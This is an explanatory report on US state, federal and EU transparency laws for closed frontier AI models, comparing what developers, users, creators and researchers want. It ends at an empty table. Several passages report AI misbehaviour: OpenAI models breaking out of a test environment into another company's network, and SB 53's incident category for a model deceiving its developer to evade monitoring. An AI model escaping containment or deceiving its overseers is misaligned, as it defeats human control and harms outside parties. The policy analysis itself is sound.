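# AI transparency legislation for closed frontier models: what each group wants and which legal instruments provide it

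## Closed frontier models and what the public cannot see

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. US laws and bills usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including major later updates, according to the bill summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

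A model's weights are numbers that scale the signals passing between the artificial neurons of its network, and they determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network predicts the training data well. These data include text, images, code and other material. Further training then turns the result into a usable assistant. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, but publishing the weights does not disclose the training data, because the weights contain no readable list of the books, websites or conversations used in training.

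The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface, if at all. Anyone can download, run, study and modify an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so others could in principle rebuild it. Fully open models are rare. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium did release weights, data and code together.

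The most capable models are closed. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places in an Artificial Analysis capability index reproduced by Mozilla, and open-weight models held the next four. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by a little over four months. Outside researchers can therefore study the weights of models nearly as capable as the leading ones, but they learn little from this about the leading models' data, safeguards or internal use.

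### What a closed developer can withhold

A person who uses a closed model sees what goes in and what comes out. Unless a law or a contract requires more, the developer decides how much outsiders learn about:

- the sources of the training data, and the terms on which the developer obtained them
- the results of tests, including tests for dangerous abilities
- the safeguards around the model and how well they work
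- changes to a model that people are already using
- incidents, such as misuse, theft of the weights or loss of control of a model
- the company's own use of the model, before release or without any release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, a broader category than frontier models that covers any large model others can build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, partly using an AI agent.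 Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, agreeing in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then contest the result or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle.

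Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although news organizations had reported many licensing deals. Eight companies disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject mix of their data, and gave outsiders no access to the data or means of replicating it.

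Companies were more willing to publish test results, especially favorable ones. Twelve of the 13 reported how capable their models were, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Eight companies described the safeguards they had trained into their models, and three published evidence of how well these worked.

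All 13 companies kept a public log of changes to their models, but six had no published system for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it hard for a business to know which version its product runs on. The average score for monitoring after release, which includes reporting security and misuse incidents, was 43%, and four companies scored zero. The index provides the least information about internal use because it scores each company on a flagship model already on the market.

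Wan and colleagues take the spread of scores as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice. If IBM can answer almost every question, they reason, nothing about the industry prevents others from doing the same. But a company with far more invested in a model has more to lose by describing how it built it. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and the same study found that developers disclosed least about the models that outside estimates rank highest in computing power. A developer facing copyright claims also has reason not to list its sources.

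The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Part of the latest fall comes from changes to the index, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the rest stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025. The low level in 2025 is therefore better established than the size of the decline. The 2025 score also mostly reflects voluntary disclosure, since the researchers gathered the reports in May and June 2025, before California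 and New York enacted their frontier laws.

Developers that release their model weights are not always more transparent than those that don't. Stanford CRFM reports that the five open-weight developers scored higher on transparency overall than the eight closed ones, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, was among the top three.

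### Three forms of transparency

The index counts what companies disclose. It does not test whether the disclosures are true, and it cannot capture what companies report confidentially to a government. Laws on frontier models use three forms of transparency, which differ in who receives the information and who can check it.

The first is publication to everyone. A developer might publish a frontier AI framework (its written plan for managing catastrophic risks) or a transparency report on a new model. Journalists, customers, competitors and courts can read these documents and hold the developer to them. But the developer writes them, is usually allowed to redact sensitive parts, and is often the only party that knows what it left out.

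Confidential reporting to a government can cover more than public disclosure, because a company can describe a security weakness to officials without revealing it to attackers. The public then has to trust the officials, and may not know the rules they apply. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House framework that gives the federal government early access to the most powerful models. Smaller developers complained that the process shut them out.

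The third form is inspection, in which an outsider examines the model, the records or the company and then reports. It is the only one of the three that lets someone other than the developer or the state test the developer's statements. Its value depends on how much the inspector may see, who pays, and who decides what appears in the report. Illinois's new law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, as Edinger (2026) explained in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* shortly before the governor signed it. California and New York considered similar requirements but dropped them. According to CSIS, their final texts leave such audits optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used one.

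A single law can use all three. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The under secretary would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

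### Mythos and the growth of concern in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to offer to the public. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws with almost no human help. Within weeks the model had identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use Mythos to find and repair such flaws before attackers could exploit them. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also received access. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October security professionals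 could apply through a three-tier scheme to use the company's most capable models, including a successor, Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos was the first system card (a developer's technical account of a model and its tests) that the company had published for a model it was withholding from general sale. It runs to more than 240 pages and covers tests for cyberattack skills, weapons risks and deceptive behaviour, along with problems that Anthropic found in its own safety processes. However, it gives little detail about the sources of the training data beyond "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", other public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and a short description of the company's web crawler.

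According to the card, Anthropic made an early version of the model widely available to its own staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review and six weeks before the announcement. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the model, but readers of the card depend on Anthropic's account for much of what they know about it. Anthropic itself decided to restrict access, which it says its safety policy did not require.

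Mythos changed the discussion in Washington, where the Trump administration had until then opposed most regulation of AI. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a formal government review of the most capable models before release. Its June executive order made such reviews voluntary. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, and in July OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's network. In a letter of 3 August, five senators cited both events and asked the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with public standards and a statutory process (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

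Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each called in writing for outside testing of frontier models before release, though they disagreed about who should make the final decision.

### The groups and the laws

Groups that agree outsiders should know more about closed frontier models want different things. Developers are generally willing to publish their safety plans, but want to protect trade secrets and security details and to follow one set of rules. Users, and businesses that build products on the models, want to know a model's limits, when it changes and what happens to the data they enter. Writers, artists, performers and other creators want to know whether their works were used as training data. Independent researchers want enough access to test developers' claims, and freedom to publish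 what they find. Civil society groups, which campaign for the wider public, want outside checks backed by penalties.

Most of the measures passed so far are modest. CSIS found that the states' most demanding proposals failed, while those close to what leading companies already did became law. Illinois went further by requiring audits, in a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). An earlier House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026).

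| Law or bill | Place | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | European Union | Law since 2024; the code is voluntary | Documentation, a public training-data summary, and safety duties for the most powerful models |
| AB 2013 | California | Signed September 2024; applies from January 2026 | Public summaries of training data |
| SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | California | Signed September 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
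| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026 | Risk reporting and annual independent audits |
| Executive Order 14409 | United States | Issued June 2026 | Voluntary government review before release |
| TRAIN Act | United States | Bill; introduced in the Senate July 2025 | A way for copyright holders to find out whether a developer used their works |
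| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | United States | Bill; unveiled 26 March 2026 | Federal disclosure rules on training and testing |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Bill; sent to House committees 23 July 2026 | Public reports, incident reports and licensed outside verifiers |

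## Developers: publish the safety plan, protect the rest

Large developers' conditions for publishing their safety plans concern who designs the safeguards, how much detail becomes public, and how many sets of rules they have to follow.

Frontier developers argue that they should design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical knowledge about how to test their models, and the methods change quickly. A statute that prescribed a particular test could be out of date before it took effect, whereas a company can revise its own plan. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, defends a version of this approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

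Developers want to redact what they publish and give officials the most sensitive material in confidence, for both commercial and security reasons. A training method may be expensive to develop, and a competitor who reads about it gets it for free. A detailed account of how a filter recognizes requests for malicious software also helps attackers get around the filter.

They also want predictable rules. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so differing deadlines and audit schedules add paperwork without necessarily making the model safer. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, as saying that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion."

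### What California's SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law closest to this position. It passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the same computing threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

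The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover discrimination, privacy breaches or most harm to individual users.

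A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to the test results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
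- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the company so that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models

SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for any of these. The company chooses its own thresholds and decides which safeguards are enough. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

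The second public document is the transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to include only a website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. Neither document has to describe the training data, which California covers separately in AB 2013.

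Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
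- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

These definitions are narrow. The first would not cover the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was injured. Without an injury, an episode like the July 2026 breakout from an OpenAI test environment would probably be reportable only under the fourth, and lawyers could dispute whether it qualified.

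Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must send to the same office. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

Under SB 53, developers may redact from their public documents whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not assign any official to review redactions routinely, but it protects some of the employees best placed to notice a misleading one. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to tell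 the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to comply with its own framework. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

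### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments that became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill was tougher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported. It also defined large developers by computing power. The amendments replaced that with a revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as a possible relief for companies that must comply in several states.

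The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the compute and revenue thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten framework subjects and the grounds for redaction. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
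| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts reasonably to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Office receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement naming their major owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years |
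| Fees | None | Large developers share the cost of running the law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Employees who report dangers | Specific protections | No specific protections in this law |
| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic research at accredited New York institutions |

From 2027, a company that operates in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, so California's longer one will matter less. New York's new office can also write rules, and may consider requiring further reports or publications if it finds they would help safety and transparency. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. New York can therefore respond faster to new kinds of risk, but developers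 cannot be sure their duties will stay the same.

### Do these laws only restate existing practice?

Critics of laws like SB 53 object that they require companies to do what the companies were already doing. The statutes partly support this objection, since both legislatures found that the major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to create, use and publish frontier AI frameworks. Legislators also removed stricter requirements before the bills passed. Both states dropped audits, and California's earlier proposals had included a "kill switch" for shutting down certain AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

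The legislatures replied that, under voluntary reporting, some developers published too little or did so inconsistently. The companies' uneven record on risk testing in the 2025 transparency index supports this. SB 53 also did not originate with the companies. A floor analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

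The laws also add legal consequences for breaking safety commitments. A developer that skips a test it promised in a voluntary framework might face little more than criticism, but under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a penalty. SB 53 also requires a company that weakens its framework to publicly explain the change. The incident-reporting deadlines and employee protections give officials and staff legal rights that no company can withdraw by editing its own policy.

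The penalty for breaking a framework also gives a company a reason to promise less. A commitment to "assess biological risks using appropriate methods" is much harder to breach than a commitment to run a named test before every release. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in carrying out its law. The words "in detail" in New York's law give its regulator somewhat firmer grounds for rejecting a vague document. Both laws make a company's promises enforceable without requiring it to promise any particular level of safety.

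### Smaller and open-weight developers

Smaller developers worry mainly about fixed costs. Writing a framework, testing for rare dangers and hiring lawyers to review each publication may cost a startup nearly as much as it costs a company a hundred times its size. A large developer can absorb that cost, and may even benefit if it discourages new competitors.

The thresholds in SB 53 are meant to prevent this. The California Legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A developer that stays below 10^26 operations has no duties under the law's transparency chapter. One that crosses the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish the short transparency report, report critical incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect employee protections. It does not need a framework,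 and the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. New York's amended law sets the same thresholds.

A startup that adapts another company's model is probably exempt as well. The adapted version may count as a frontier model, because the computing power used to train the original is included in its total. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold. A small company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for medical records would not normally meet that definition.

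Neither state exempts open-weight models. Both laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. Article 53(2) of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Open-weight developers have difficulty detecting incidents because they cannot see how others use downloaded copies. California's 15-day period begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so the law does not require it to monitor every copy. A large open-weight developer must still explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk, even though anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards.

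Revenue is an imperfect measure of which companies can afford to comply with the rules, or of which models are dangerous. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act takes research spending into account instead. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Franklin, who supports the bill, said that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would spare smaller innovators. That test would also cover a rich company that has not yet started selling.

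California's thresholds may change. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, after considering the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training begins if the law will apply. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could lower small developers' computing costs, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

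### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the company's preferred national rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*, OpenAI published it on 2 June, the day after the White House issued its executive order on frontier AI and the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts the common elements nationally and overrides state laws on the same risks.

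The common elements come from California, New York and Illinois. Developers would publish frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. They would report incidents involving deployed models, protect unreleased weights and not punish employees who raise credible concerns. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed the rules and its own framework. OpenAI's proposal is stricter on this point than California's or New York's law.

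OpenAI also wants a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Either way, the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

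The blueprint also proposes periodic technical assessments by organizations that CAISI certifies, covering security, powerful models used inside companies, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. The results would go to CAISI. So OpenAI accepts that outsiders should examine the models as well as the paperwork, provided the federal government sets the standards and the developer keeps the final decision on release. The blueprint gives no date for the evaluations or the assessments, and CAISI would first need funding and legal authority from Congress.

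### The dispute over Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added similar outside examinations to an economic development bill. Anthropic, which favours stronger state laws while there is no federal standard, called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports. OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

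The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the bill, would require a large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days on the models it has released and on any substantially more capable models it uses internally. The report would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had complied with its other publication and safety duties.

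The most contested requirement is an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk themselves, considering the model's capabilities and safeguards. They would also check whether the company's risk report was complete, its reasoning sound and its redactions appropriate. They would have access to unredacted documents and the company's most capable models, though the company could require them to work on its premises and forbid copying. The evaluators, rather than the company, would publish the public version of their report within 30 days of delivering it.

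OpenAI prefers the Illinois audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules and makes the disclosures the law requires. Fowler compares that audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI warned that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from attack. In August it wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill, asking them to copy Illinois, and it later said that independent assessments should happen at the federal level, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter summary of reporting by The Information. In the same summary, Google objects that no standards for such testing exist yet, so a company could not know what would count as compliance.

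Little in the amendment supports OpenAI's warning about delay. The evaluations follow a calendar, and a developer could release a model without waiting for one. Ryan reports that the state also could not use the findings to halt development. Frequent evaluations would still take up the time of the staff who prepare releases, which could slow releases indirectly. But the compulsory federal test in OpenAI's own blueprint would affect release dates more directly, because it would have to take place before release.

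Google's objection is harder to answer. Evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 for companies already large enough to qualify, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to develop standards for evaluators' qualifications. The first evaluators could therefore start work before those standards existed. The standards would also cover only who may evaluate a model, not how to measure the risk. Supporters can reply that evaluators must publish their methods, so other experts could criticize and improve them, but early reports from different evaluators might be hard to compare.

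The House version of the economic development bill, which passed by 148 votes to 2, has no provisions on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers began working on a compromise on 30 July and had not reached one by 3 December (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill lapses unless both chambers pass an agreed text by 5 January 2027.

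## Users and businesses that build on models: limits, changes and data use

The California and New York laws concern catastrophic risk, but most people who use a chatbot have more ordinary worries. Someone who asks about a rash, a lease or a tax form wants to know how far to trust the answer, whether the company keeps the conversation, and whether the model still behaves as it did last month.

A business that builds a product on a closed model shares these worries and has legal duties of its own. For example, a company that sells software that screens job applicants may have to show that the software does not discriminate. The company cannot examine the model's weights or training data, so it depends on documentation from the developer. A large customer can demand that documentation in a contract, but a small one usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, as individuals do.

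In the United States, a House bill comes closest to what individual users want. The European Union already requires developers to inform businesses that build on their models.

### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 26 March 2026. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to write disclosure rules within a year. The FTC would have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), other federal offices, and outside groups including AI companies, academics and consumer advocates.

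The rules would apply to anyone offering a foundation model, or services from one, if the model meets any of three thresholds:

- it performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety
- it has more than 10 million users a month, including people who use it through other companies' products, or more than 10 million downloads a month
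- its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later training by the same company

The bill puts users and downloads in separate clauses, but a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird groups them together.

These thresholds cover many more models than SB 53 does. A small, cheap model inside a popular phone app could qualify on its number of users alone, and there is no revenue test. The capability threshold is vague enough to cover even more models. Almost any current model can write convincing scam emails, and so arguably poses a significant risk to consumer protection.

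The bill is less clear about how it would treat a small company that sells a service running on someone else's model. The thresholds apply to the model, not the seller, so a start-up with 500 customers might fall under the rules because millions of other people use the same model. But a company whose covered model is built on another covered model would only have to link to the original developer's disclosures and describe its own significant changes. The FTC would also have to offer small and new businesses templates, advice and a three-month period without penalties.

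The rules would have to cover eight subjects:

- the sources of the training data, how the company collects data, and whether and how it collects and keeps data while people use the model
- the size and composition of the training data
- the company's procedures for managing data
- the model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, version, release date, past edits and knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end), along with the company's procedures for handling incidents
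- the languages it supports
- the company's efforts to follow NIST's risk-management framework, a similar federally approved standard, or a specification of how a model should behave
- the model's performance on public or industry-standard tests, including its precautions where a wrong or harmful answer is more likely
- the computing power used to train and run it

The item on performance lists twelve sensitive areas, including weapons, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but also medical questions, loans and housing, hiring, education, elections, and information relating to children and older people. SB 53 has nothing comparable.

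The sponsors argue for the bill largely by pointing to these everyday uses. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), Beyer argued that the bill would help users decide whether to trust a model for a particular purpose, and gave the examples of biased models leading to "rejections for housing or loan applications, or faulty medical decisions". The disclosures would only partly help in such cases because they describe a model in general. A rejected loan applicant would not learn from them whether the bank had used the model or how it had affected the decision.

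The bill also does not guarantee that information on all eight subjects would become public, because the FTC would decide what companies must publish and what they need only submit to the agency. Companies would put the public part on their own websites in a "consumer-friendly format", and the FTC would collect similar information on a central site in a machine-readable format. A system card could satisfy some or all of the requirements.

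Companies could redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with other federal laws, if they briefly justified each redaction. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not list trade secrets as a ground for redaction. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he did not want companies to give away their "secret sauce", but under the bill the protection of trade secrets would depend mostly on how much detail the FTC required.

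The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of its existing rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The bill adds no new penalties, as Alston & Bird note, and gives users no right to sue. At least 14 days before taking enforcement action, the agency would have to tell the company that the rules apply to it.

"Fully open-source" models would be exempt, but the bill does not define the term. Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, so the exemption would be very narrow if that definition applied. On a looser reading, a company could avoid the rules by publishing its model's weights under a permissive licence. The download threshold supports the stricter reading, because it would have little purpose if every downloadable model were exempt.

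### Support for the bill and its prospects

The AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the nonprofit Mental Health America endorsed H.R. 8094. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that the bill would help standardize what companies already publish. The industry group TechNet supported federal transparency rules in general. But H.R. 8094 would not give companies the single national standard they want, because it has no clause overriding state laws.

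Critics quoted in the same article worried about the FTC and about lawsuits. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist there, thought companies might be wary of the FTC's rulemaking while the agency faces accusations of politicization. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, saw the bill as a way to create "further avenues for litigation". The bill creates no private lawsuits, but copyright holders and injured users could use companies' disclosures as evidence in cases under other laws. Whether that is a defect depends on the merits of those cases.

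LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill by late August after its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. On 24 September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a separate transparency bill that the FTC would also enforce, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

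H.R. 8094 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if it became law before then, the FTC would have a year to write the rules and companies would have another 90 days to prepare, so users might not see the first disclosures until early 2028.

### What EU law gives to businesses that build on a model

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build such a model into their own AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must allow "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable these companies to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect their trade secrets. The Act's open-source exemption covers this duty only if the developer publishes the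 model's weights and information on its architecture and use.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the documentation that model providers give to businesses building on their models. These include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, size and architecture, input and output formats, the technical means for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results.

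A voluntary code of practice adds a standard form and some deadlines. The *Model Documentation Form* marks which items go to downstream providers and which go only to regulators, on request. A business building on the model receives the intended uses, the broad categories of training data and the methods used to clean them. Only regulators can obtain the description of the training process, the measures against bias, and which fields, regions and languages the data cover. So a company selling recruitment software would not learn from the form what the developer did about bias in the data, although it may have to answer for biased results.

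Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a business that builds on a model can ask the developer for information beyond the code's standard documentation form. Developers that sign the code must supply what the business needs to understand the model or comply with the AI Act, within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This right to ask may be more useful than the form, since a business knows better than a regulator which weakness would break its product. But the developer can still refuse to reveal confidential business information, and the code does not specify how to settle disagreements about what is necessary.

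The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's documentation duties.

### A clinic choosing a chatbot

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines in English and Spanish. It plans to buy one from a software vendor, whose product runs on a closed frontier model made by a large developer. The clinic's position would differ under each instrument:

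| The clinic's question | California's SB 53 | H.R. 8094, if enacted | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
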